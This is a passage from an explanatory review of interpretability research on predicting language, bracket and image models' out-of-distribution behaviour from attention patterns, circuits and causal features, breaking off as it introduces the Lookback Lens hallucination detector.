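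*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break and compare that number with the length of earlier lines. Some of the heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one.

In a wider range of texts, the researchers saw these heads attend to the string "@@" instead. Files that list changes to code use this string as a separator, and there it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention and disrupt the model's count.

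The researchers inserted the string "@@" into a passage without changing the length of the line. The heads did attend partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. For comparison, they also inserted 180 different two-character strings. Most made a line break somewhat less probable, but it was still the model's most likely prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly strings that appear in code or serve as separators.

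This is good evidence for a mechanism because the attention pattern led to a specific, unlikely prediction, and both the pattern and the output changed as expected. The comparison strings matter because they show that almost any odd insertion does a little harm. To confirm that the shift in attention causes the error, one could leave "@@" in the text and make the heads use their original attention weights, which should restore the correct line break.

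#### From symbols to sentences

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether heads identified on artificial prompts also matter for ordinary language. Their artificial prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two answers, such as "yes" or "no", neither of which is correct. They increased the number of Bs from 50 to 150 and measured how far the model's preference between the answers moved. They then looked for small sets of heads that removed this effect when ablated and reproduced it when patched.

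The test in ordinary language used 16 short reports about something with two possible states, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both counted for "open". The reports mentioned each state equally often, so counting words could not give the answer. Each question came with a reversed form that had the opposite answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would get half of them wrong.

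Pythia-410M answered 77.2% correctly. The researchers then ablated eight heads at a time.

| Heads ablated | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chosen on ordinary-language prompts | 15.2 |
| Chosen only on symbols | 8.2 |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 0.8 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model was 27.2 points above chance. The heads chosen on symbols account for 30% of that margin and those chosen on ordinary language for 56%, so transfer was partial. In a larger follow-up, the loss was 7.4 points for the same model, 8.6 for Pythia-1B and 4.9 for GPT-2. None of these averages has a confidence interval, and the follow-up chose its heads only once per model, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

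The heads' role is also unclear. Both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh evidence or just help produce those two words. A further experiment on the symbols makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. A set of heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Repeating the ordinary-language test with different answer words would help settle this.

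Attention patterns played no part in choosing these heads, and they mostly don't explain the heads' effect. Li, Khargonekar and Shen separately patched where a head attends (its pattern) and what it writes (its values). For three of the four symbol orderings, the values reproduced 85% to 92% of the effect, while the pattern reproduced 12% to 35%. In the fourth, which places all the Cs before the Bs, the pattern reproduced 72% and the values 61%.

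How similar the inputs looked did not predict whether heads chosen on one kind would be useful on another. When the researchers chose eight heads using one ordering of the symbols and patched them using another, the results ranged from a close match to a worse mismatch than with no patching. Yet heads chosen on symbols had a clear effect on questions about written reports.

### Planning a test

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a claim such as "head 5.3 finds the subject and copies its number".

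Before running the model, the researcher should write down the prediction and the range of results that would count as a success. Without a range set in advance, a score of 2.59 can look like impressive generalisation, even though it would be a failure if the predicted range were 0.8 to 1.2. The prediction should cover the attention pattern as well as the output, and state which ablation the test will use.

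The new inputs should include some for which rival accounts lead to different predictions. The first two of these sentences test whether head 5.3 attends to the subject rather than to the nearest noun or the first noun.

| Text before the verb | Subject | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet often | keys | cabinet | keys |
| Near the cabinets the key often | key | key | cabinets |
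| The keys to the cabinets often | keys | cabinets | keys |

In the last sentence, every rule leads to a plural verb, so only the attention pattern could show which rule the head follows. The model's accuracy on each type of sentence is also worth checking, because a ratio becomes unstable if the model gives the two verb forms nearly equal probabilities.

The researcher next needs to measure how much the effect varies by chance. Suppose flattening the head's pattern lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on the original sentences, and 95% of repeated draws from those sentences differ by less than 0.3. An effect of 1.8 on equally many new sentences would be consistent with no change, while an effect of 0.9 would be a real decline. If the researcher found the head through a search, they should also repeat that search on fresh sentences of the original kind, to see how much the choice of head and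 its effect vary when the template stays the same.

Finally, the researcher should measure the pattern and the effect of the intervention separately on each type of new sentence, because they can come apart:

- If the head still attends to the subject but flattening its pattern no longer matters, another component may have taken over or overridden it.
- If it attends elsewhere but still affects the verb in the right direction, earlier layers may have moved the subject's number to a different position. Patching the head's values would test this.
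- If it attends to the wrong noun and pushes the verb the wrong way, the original description fitted only the original sentences. Something similar happened in the bracket models, where some heads favoured the opposite tokens on OOD strings.
- If both the pattern and the effect hold up, the claim extends to that type of sentence.

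## Predicting a model's out-of-distribution rule from its attention

The transfer tests on indirect objects and similar tasks began with a mechanism in one model and checked it on new prompts. Li and colleagues instead trained hundreds of models and tried to predict, from each model's attention patterns on familiar inputs, which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. This requires many models, because nobody can tell from a single model whether an attention pattern and a behaviour usually go together.

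### 270 models and two rules

The models classify strings made from one type of bracket as valid or invalid. Both the counting rule and the nesting rule require equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only the nesting rule also requires that the nesting depth never fall below zero. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither.

The string "))((()" separates the two rules.

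| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it at the first bracket, which closes a bracket that was never opened. The OOD test consists of 1,000 such strings, with equal counts but bad nesting. Li and colleagues define accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts scores 0% and a model that checks nesting perfectly scores 100%.

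The models differed in the number of layers (one, two or three), heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Each of the 18 combinations was trained 15 times with different random starting weights and data orders, giving 270 models. The models are tiny, with between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on new in-distribution strings.

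Their OOD accuracy varied widely. Sixty-six models scored 0%, and 61 of those had one layer. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of them rejected every OOD string. Training settings explain part of this variation. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting, but made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to learn counting. Chance also mattered. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

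Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule on the OOD strings. They accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. On ID data this shortcut would misclassify half of the invalid strings, so these models must have used something else there, and no ID accuracy test could have revealed the shortcut. Li and colleagues think that the shortcut is left over from early training, when many one-layer models seem to pass through a similar phase, and that the finished models suppress it only on ID strings.

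### Heads that track depth

The models give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how much weight each head puts on each bracket when it updates that marker. They call a bracket a violation token if the depth there is below zero. In "))((()", only the first three brackets are violation tokens.

A head tracks depth on a string if it passes Li and colleagues' threshold test on these two kinds of token, whichever kind gets more weight. Suppose a head gives the six brackets weights of 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.07, and the remaining 0.12 to the markers at the start and end. A threshold of 0.15 separates the first three brackets, which are the violation tokens, from the other three, so this head gives more weight to violation tokens on this string.

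A head that passes on the required 80% of strings is a hierarchical head. Nearly all such heads belong to one of two types, which have to meet the same criterion:

- A violation-detecting head favours violation tokens.
- A sign-matching head favours violation tokens if the string ends at a negative depth, and the other tokens if it ends at zero or above.

Among the models with a hierarchical head on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This makes sense because a first-layer head receives only individual tokens and their positions, while depth depends on all the brackets so far.

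The definition of a sign-matching head groups zero with the positive depths, but nothing in the ID data forces a head to do the same. In that data, only invalid strings contain violation tokens, and invalid strings have unequal counts, so they never end at zero. Every OOD string contains violation tokens and ends at zero. A quarter of the ID sign-matching heads switched to favouring violation tokens on OOD strings, while no ID violation-detecting head switched in the opposite direction.

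### How well the heads predict

The simplest forecast is that a model will follow the nesting rule if it has at least one hierarchical head on ID data. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as nesting if its OOD accuracy was above 50%. Of the models with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule (precision 0.96), but the forecast missed about a third of the nesting models (recall 0.68). The absence of a hierarchical head is therefore weak evidence that a model only counts, as one would expect if uniform attention is enough to check nesting.

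High precision is easier when most models have the property anyway. With two layers and the strongest weight decay, every model followed the nesting rule, so any forecast of nesting for those models would have been correct. Li and colleagues therefore compared the head rule with two other predictors, using models that none of the predictors had been fitted to. One predictor used only the hyperparameters (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The other used five statistics of the attention weights on ID strings, such as the largest weight and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string. For each statistic, it took the highest, average and lowest value across a model's heads.

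| AUROC for predicting nesting | Random split | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the random splits, they fitted the predictors on 150 models, tested them on the other 120, and repeated this 50 times. These splits include the one-layer models, which are easy cases for every predictor because they never learn nesting and never have hierarchical heads. The hyperparameters predicted best, so someone who knew how a model had been trained would have made better forecasts from that than from its attention.

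#### Models trained the same way

For the last column, Li and colleagues held out all 30 models that shared one depth and one level of weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the rest. They could do this for only six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay, because the other three did not contain both nesting and non-nesting models.

This design almost guarantees the hyperparameters' drop to 0.54. The 30 models in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the only hyperparameter that can tell them apart is the number of heads, which had no significant effect on OOD accuracy. The result therefore shows that hyperparameters can't separate models trained in the same way, but it isn't evidence that lessons about hyperparameters fail to carry over to new settings.

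The comparison within held-out groups is still the most important because it removes a confounder. In the random splits, an attention pattern could predict nesting just by revealing how many layers a model has. Within a held-out group it can't, so the head rule's AUROC of 0.73 has to come from differences between models with nearly identical training. As described, the head rule has nothing to fit, so its decline from 0.85 probably reflects the loss of easy comparisons between models with different settings. An AUROC of 0.73 is useful for choosing which models to examine first, but not reliable enough to certify a model.

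A breakdown by setting supports the same conclusion. In every multi-layer setting where OOD accuracy varied widely, the median model without a hierarchical head did no better than the bottom quarter of models with one. Li and colleagues did not report a predictor that combined hyperparameters with attention, so the random splits don't show how much attention would add to the 0.95.

The attention statistics did about as well as the head rule, although none of them is defined in terms of depth or nesting. The information is evidently spread across the attention patterns, and using it doesn't require recognising a hierarchical head. But the statistics are useful only after someone has trained a predictor on many models with known OOD behaviour. The head rule came from thinking about the task, so a researcher could have proposed it after looking at a single model, although showing that it works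 took many models.

### What happens when the patterns are flattened

To test whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues made attention uniform in every head of a model and measured its accuracy again. They changed all the heads at once so that every model received the same treatment, regardless of how many hierarchical heads it had.

| Data used to classify the heads | Head type in the model | OOD accuracy after flattening |
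|---|---|---|
| OOD strings | Violation-detecting | Falls |
| OOD strings | Sign-matching | Rises |
| ID strings | Violation-detecting | Tends to fall |
| ID strings | Sign-matching | Tends to fall |

The surprising result is in the second row. Models with sign-matching heads on OOD strings were more likely than others to follow the nesting rule, yet they followed it better when their attention weights were made equal. The effect had the same direction when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each attention pattern with its average over the OOD set instead of with equal weights. Ablating a single head had a smaller effect, even though the published comparison shows only the most influential head in each model.

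The reversal concerns heads that researchers can identify only once they have the OOD strings. A forecast has to use heads classified on ID data, because the OOD strings are supposed to be unseen. For those heads, shown in the last row, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy regardless of type. So the pattern a researcher would use for the forecast does not, on average, work against the predicted behaviour. The heads that switch from sign-matching to violation-detecting probably account for some of the difference between the two classifications.

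#### Small effects on familiar strings

Flattening lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the ablation only on ID data would have concluded that these models hardly need their attention patterns, which is false for the OOD strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate on ID strings but become unreliable OOD. A simpler possibility is that the models need no backup on ID strings, because counting is enough to classify all of them and flattened, uniform attention is enough for counting. As in Huang's copying test, accuracy near 100% can also hide damage, and if nearly all the ID effects are close to zero, they can't correlate strongly with anything. Measuring the change in the model's raw score for "valid" would avoid this problem.

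### English questions

The current version of the paper adds a second population of models, which turn statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in every training sentence but different words in the OOD sentences. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

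Li and colleagues studied 79 models with six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters. The models differ essentially only in their random seeds, and all of them handle in-distribution (ID) sentences perfectly. In each model's first three layers, Li and colleagues looked for a head that, at the marker where the model starts writing the question, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. They varied both cut-offs over a wide range, and models with such a head always had higher average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than models without one.

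The head predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Fifty-nine models had the head, so these figures imply the following counts.

| | Follows the main-clause rule | Does not | Share that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 76% |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All models | 53 | 26 | 67% |

A precision of 0.76 is only modestly better than the 67% from forecasting the main-clause rule for every model. The head's absence is also informative, because only 40% of models without it follow that rule. On held-out models, with a slightly different definition of success, the head had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the five general statistics. These models share one training recipe, so hyperparameters can't explain the result.

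Li and colleagues call the head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", but the ID sentences can't establish that it detects the main clause's auxiliary. That auxiliary is always the first one in those sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Head 5.3 is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be attending to the subject or to the nearest noun. The forecast still works to some extent, but that can't be simply because the head visibly follows the main-clause rule.

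Ablating these heads had almost no effect on OOD accuracy and left ID accuracy perfect. Flattening their patterns changed OOD accuracy by −0.007 on average (95% interval −0.020 to 0.004), and replacing them with average patterns changed it by +0.002. These heads predict the rule but don't detectably support or oppose it. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket models "a proof of existence", not a general result.

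### Why a head might predict a rule without supporting it

Li and colleagues rule out the explanation that the sign-matching heads are remnants of early training, like the first-bracket shortcut. Weight decay tends to remove parts that a model no longer needs, but OOD sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with it. Several other explanations remain, and more than one could be true.

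The depth-tracking heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, and the model may have no use for them. One could test this by penalising their attention pattern during training. If the heads disappear and just as many models learn the rule, models don't need the heads to learn it. If fewer models learn it, the heads may have helped during training even though the finished model doesn't need them.

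A common cause would produce similar results. Suppose some models compute depth in their first layer. Later heads could then track depth, and later feed-forward layers could use the same information to reject badly nested strings. Among models whose first layers represent depth equally well, having a depth-tracking head should then no longer predict nesting. Erasing the depth information should disrupt both the head's pattern and the nesting rule. Checkpoints saved during training could help distinguish a common cause from a side effect, because a common cause has to appear before both the head and the rule.

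Malfunction is a natural explanation for heads that are harmful only on OOD strings. A sign-matching head may do something useful when a string ends well above or below zero, but push the model towards the wrong answer when it ends at exactly zero. To test this, a researcher could take badly nested strings with final depths of, say, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and flatten only that head. If the head malfunctions, it should push towards the wrong answer only at or near zero. Both rules reject strings that end at other depths, so accuracy on those strings would be close to 100% and the researcher would have to measure the model's raw scores.

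Backup circuits could explain the small ID effects, but not the reversal. Li and colleagues flattened every head at once, so any backup would have to work with uniform attention, as counting does. If the flattened models fall back on counting, they should start to accept the OOD strings, which have equal counts. The models with violation-detecting heads did move in that direction. The next step would be to find which components contribute more on ID strings after the flattening and remove those too.

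### Prediction as a goal in itself

Li and colleagues argue that predicting a model's behaviour on unseen inputs is worthwhile whether or not the prediction rests on a cause. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by changing something inside the model and checking the effect, which shows whether they can control the model. But someone deciding whether to use the model wants to know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. On this view, "this model processes brackets hierarchically" is a good description if it predicts the model's behaviour correctly, even if no single head carries out the rule.

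Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) make a similar case by analogy with medicine in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. Doctors used cholesterol levels to estimate the risk of heart disease before anyone had worked out how the body processes fats. Chou and colleagues propose finding comparable markers in neural networks by experiment, then testing them on models in real use.

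Li and colleagues accept the objection that the bracket and question tasks are artificial. They expect the method to be harder to apply to large models, where individual heads matter less and random variation between training runs has a smaller effect. With less variation, there would also be fewer differences between runs to predict from attention patterns.

A more serious problem is that the researchers already knew the candidate rules. Anyone who can state both rules can write strings on which they give different answers and run the model on them, which is quicker and more reliable than examining its attention. Forecasting from ID data is useful only when the important inputs are unavailable, and in that case the candidate rules may be unknown too. Li and colleagues, for example, had planned for two rules and discovered the third, the first-bracket shortcut, by looking at the models' OOD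 answers.

It is also unclear what to do when there is only one model. Training all the bracket models took about 25 hours on a single high-end processor, but nobody will train a large commercial model 270 times. One could calibrate a marker on a population of smaller models and apply it to the large one, assuming that the correlation holds at the larger scale. The held-out settings come closest to testing that assumption, but they cover only a small change, from one depth or level of weight decay to another.

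### Forecasts beyond brackets

Other researchers have made forecasts about larger models and real data, but mostly from other internal quantities than attention patterns.

#### Position or content

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) work most directly with attention in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They shuffle the tokens in a head's input and classify the head as positional if its attention weights stay at the same positions, or symbolic if the weights follow the tokens.

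Two 12-layer models, each with one head per layer, were trained on different tasks. In the number task, the model reads a number and goes back that many steps, and the token it finds there may give a further instruction. In the letter task, the model goes back to the pair that begins with a given letter. The number model developed both positional and symbolic heads, but the letter model used only symbolic ones.

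The forecast concerns longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues define a head's discrepancy as the largest possible gap between its highest and second-highest attention scores at a given length. If the gap is close to zero, the head can't pick out the right token. They built a simple head for each task and proved upper bounds on its discrepancy for an input of $n$ tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n) \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

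Here θ is the angle by which the model rotates its queries and keys for each step in position, and ω is a full circle divided by the number of letters. The values from the trained models (θ = 0.8 for numbers, θ = 0.0027 for letters, and eight letters) give the following bounds.

| Length | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.077 | 0.263 |
| 100 tokens | 0.002 | 0.130 |

The bound falls by 97% for the number task and by about half for the letter task, so the letter model should handle long inputs much better. Its accuracy did stay above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model could handle almost no extra length. The added tokens came before the part that contained the answer, so they didn't make either task harder in principle.

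The theory predicted the order correctly but not the limit. Taken literally, the letter bound reaches zero at about 291 tokens, where the trained model was still accurate. The bound describes a head with a single rotation angle, but the trained model uses many.

Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results fit the forecast, but the researchers tested only the models' answers, not their attention heads, so the results would also fit any other explanation of why language models count positions poorly. The experiment also compared two tasks, so it doesn't show which of several models trained on the same task will generalise, which is what Li and colleagues tried to predict.

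#### Image models

In an image classifier, the last hidden layer's vectors for all the images of one class form a cloud. Chou and colleagues calculated the shape of these clouds from ID images only. For their OOD test, they measured how useful the networks' features were for classifying images from new classes. In one experiment with networks trained on ten classes, those with nearly the same ID accuracy differed markedly on this test, and the shape of the clouds predicted the results better than ID accuracy did.

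One marker is the cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for telling classes apart. A lower dimension makes the ID classes easier to separate when the other measures are held fixed, but it was associated with worse transfer. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation. They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always had higher ID accuracy, but where the older set had higher values on the markers, it transferred better.

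In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive two scores from circuits in vision transformers, which process images, by estimating how much each connection between components matters. The first score, for choosing among models before deployment, depends on how deep in the network the important connections lie. The second, for monitoring a model in use, measures how far its circuit on new images differs from its circuit on familiar ones. Neither score needs labels for the new images. The researchers report that the scores correlate with performance better than existing measures do, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

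The monitoring score can be used without a population of models. *Inside-Out* used a single model for each dataset and varied the images instead, for example by taking tissue slides from different hospitals, according to its supplement. It used artificially altered images, such as ones with added fog or noise, to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Because the score needs images from the new conditions, it can detect that a model has probably become less accurate but can't forecast this before such images exist.

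In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) find a separate circuit for each class of image and compare the circuits across domains, such as photographs and sketches. Their score is high if each class keeps the same circuit in both domains and different classes have different circuits. Across 48 models, its rank correlation with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. They also prove that ranking models by this score recovers the true ranking, given enough domains. But the proof assumes the main thing one would want to establish, that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher score, and the evidence for that assumption is the correlation.

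| Study | Internal quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Attention patterns on ID inputs | Which rule a model follows OOD |
| Urrutia and colleagues | Whether attention follows position or content | Whether accuracy survives longer inputs |
| Chou and colleagues | Shape of each class's cloud of vectors | How well features transfer to new classes |
| Peng and colleagues | Strength of connections in a circuit | Accuracy on new kinds of image |
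| Banerjee and colleagues | Similarity of class circuits across domains | Ranking of models by OOD accuracy |

#### What the image results have to beat

The bracket models all had nearly perfect ID accuracy, so it could not predict how they would differ on OOD inputs. ID accuracy varies more among image models, and for them it is a strong baseline. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for 12 pairs of domains from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaged over those pairs, ID accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, and one of the best circuit scores had 0.90, a small gain for choosing the best model from a list. The circuit score had a clearer advantage in its linear fit to OOD accuracy, with an average R² of 0.86 against 0.77 for ID accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues also used PACS, but with other models and a different training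 set-up, so their 0.88 can't be compared directly with these figures. It also can't be judged without knowing how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for the same models.

Differences in training are another confounder. The vision transformers in *Inside-Out* started from six kinds of initial weights. On PACS, those that started from random weights averaged 48% ID and 20% OOD, while those first trained on a large general image collection averaged 97% and 68%. A score could rank these models well just by separating those trained on more data beforehand from the rest. Someone who already knows each model's training history needs to know whether the score can also rank models with the same history. Li and colleagues tested this by holding out whole training settings.

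## Predicting which individual answers will fail

The forecasts for bracket and image models were about a whole model, either which rule it follows or how accurate it will be. Someone who has already chosen a model needs to know which of its answers to a batch of unfamiliar inputs are wrong. A predictor has to score each answer without access to the correct one. Researchers fit the predictor on ID inputs, for which they have the correct answers, and then test it on OOD inputs.

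### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues, who devised the lira-sign test, ran the most thorough study of this problem, mainly on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They picked five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out. For each task, they chose two ways of changing the prompts that made the model less accurate but kept the correct method the same.

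| Task | What the model has to do | Shifts, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Lira signs (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
| Indirect object | Name the person who appears only once | Chinese names (98% → 83%); a question about a story (98% → 71%) |
| Cities | Give the country a city is in | Field names in another language (90% → 86%); examples all from one country (90% → 78%) |
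| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Choose the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65% → 60%); an extra option, "The correct answer is A" (65% → 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Avoid revealing that a passage comes from the books, as instructed | Longer passages (97% → 96%); a reworded request (97% → 92%) |

The predictors belong to three families. The first is output confidence, the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The second uses probes, linear classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually choose where to attach a probe by convention, often at the last token of the prompt, without testing whether the model uses the information there.

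The third family uses only features that passed a causal test. Huang and colleagues searched the residual stream for directions that carry one step of the task. A direction scores well if swapping the values along it between two prompts changes the answer as the proposed algorithm implies, so the search is a form of activation patching on part of a vector. In the price task, one direction was enough for each of the two steps, which check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound.

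### Two methods on the price-range task

Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a ₤9.50 item costs between ₤4 and ₤9. Counterfactual simulation tests whether that answer agrees with the model's internal checks.

1. Work out what the answer implies. "Yes" requires both checks to be true.
2. Take a dollar prompt that the model correctly answers "no" because the price is too high, such as $15 for a range of $4 to $9.
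3. Replace the upper-bound direction in that prompt with its value from the lira prompt, and leave everything else alone. If the lira prompt's upper-bound check came out true, the answer should change to "yes".
4. Do the same for the lower-bound check, using a dollar prompt in which the price is too low.
5. Repeat with other dollar prompts. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

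If the model's upper-bound check on ₤9.50 came out false or borderline, many of the swaps will fail, and the low score means the "yes" is probably wrong. When the model answers "no", the researchers insert its two checks into dollar prompts whose answer is "yes", and one of the checks should change that answer to "no".

The method doesn't use the correct answer, so it can give a wrong answer a high score. For example, if the model firmly but wrongly computes that 9.50 is below 9, both swaps succeed. The method can also wrongly flag a correct answer. If the model computes that answer in a different way, the expected direction may have a meaningless value, which makes the swaps fail.

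Value probing takes less compute and needs no swaps once the researchers have found the direction. They train a linear classifier on ID prompts to predict the value of the check, and use the probability of the more likely value as the score. Suppose "true" prompts cluster around +3 along the direction and "false" ones around −3, and the classifier converts a position *z* into a probability of "true" of 1/(1 + e^−z). A position of 3 scores 0.95, and a position of 0.2 scores 0.55, which suggests that the model did not clearly represent either value.

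Huang and colleagues expect low scores for values between the clusters and for values beyond all of them. With a single direction, however, values beyond the clusters get high scores. For example, a position of 8 would score 0.9997 even if no dollar prompt had produced it.

### Results

The table gives the ID and OOD AUROC for one shift per task. The confidence column uses the first tokens of the answer, and the probe column uses the last token of the prompt.

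| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, lira signs | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Cities, another language | 0.796 → 0.874 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.603 → 0.691 | 0.908 → 0.939 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
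| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.682 → 0.626 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.774 → 0.846 | 0.919 → 0.860 |
| Average of all tasks and all ten shifts | 0.803 → 0.723 | 0.883 → 0.714 | 0.773 → 0.745 | 0.904 → 0.862 |

The conventional probe almost matched counterfactual simulation on ID inputs, but its performance dropped far more under the shifts. Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over prior baselines. This figure appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the gap between 0.862 and 0.723.

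The advantage shrinks to about 0.06 when the comparison uses the best non-causal predictor for each shift, which gives an average of 0.798. This comparison is too generous to the non-causal predictors, since nobody would know in advance which one to use. But it shows that part of the 13.84-point gap comes from using a single baseline across very different tasks.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the ordinary probe in both its procedure and its features. Comparing probes of the same kind on the causal features and at the last token isolates the effect of the features. In the price, indirect-object and city tasks, probes on the causal features averaged 0.81 over the six shifts, and probes at the last token averaged 0.70. The other two tasks are excluded because their causal features are also at the last token. Choosing features by their causal role therefore seems to help by itself, although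 on the story version of the indirect-object task, a probe on features outside the mechanism scored higher (0.749) than the probe on causal features (0.665).

#### Where the advantage is small

For the city task, Huang and colleagues varied which country the prompt's examples came from. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy hardly fell, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.931 for counterfactual simulation. The causal method was worth the extra work only when the shift substantially reduced accuracy.

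The advantage was also small on MMLU. The known mechanism there covers only how the model selects the position of an option, which works the same way across all 57 subjects. It can work as usual even when the model lacks knowledge of the subject, such as abstract algebra. On the longer Harry Potter passages, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931, well ahead of counterfactual simulation.

Some features in early layers had a causal effect, in that swapping them reliably changed the answer, but they were poor predictors of whether the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easy early steps properly whether or not its final answer is right.

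#### What the method needs

The method requires knowing at least part of an algorithm that the model uses for the task and finding where the model represents the algorithm's steps. For this search, Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs drawn from 1,024 in-distribution prompts that the model had answered correctly. They did not need examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. The best version also needs a rule for extracting the answer from the text, and each test input requires many runs of the model, one for every swap. Huang and colleagues left out the method when they tested a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it requires.

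Their test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect how useful the flags are, because it changes the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced set, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. Among 1,000 answers to lira prompts, about 90 are wrong. The predictor would flag 72 of those and 182 right answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

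All the internal features in this study are directions in the residual stream, not attention patterns. The results support choosing features by causal tests, but they provide no evidence that attention maps can identify wrong answers.

### Detectors built on attention weights

The best-known early detector that does use attention is the one Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built to find hallucinations, here meaning statements that a supplied document does not support. They reasoned that a model that makes something up will attend less to the document and more to its own recent words. For each head, they divide the average weight on a document token by the sum of that average and the average weight on a newly written token:

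$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{document}}}{\bar A_{\text{document}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

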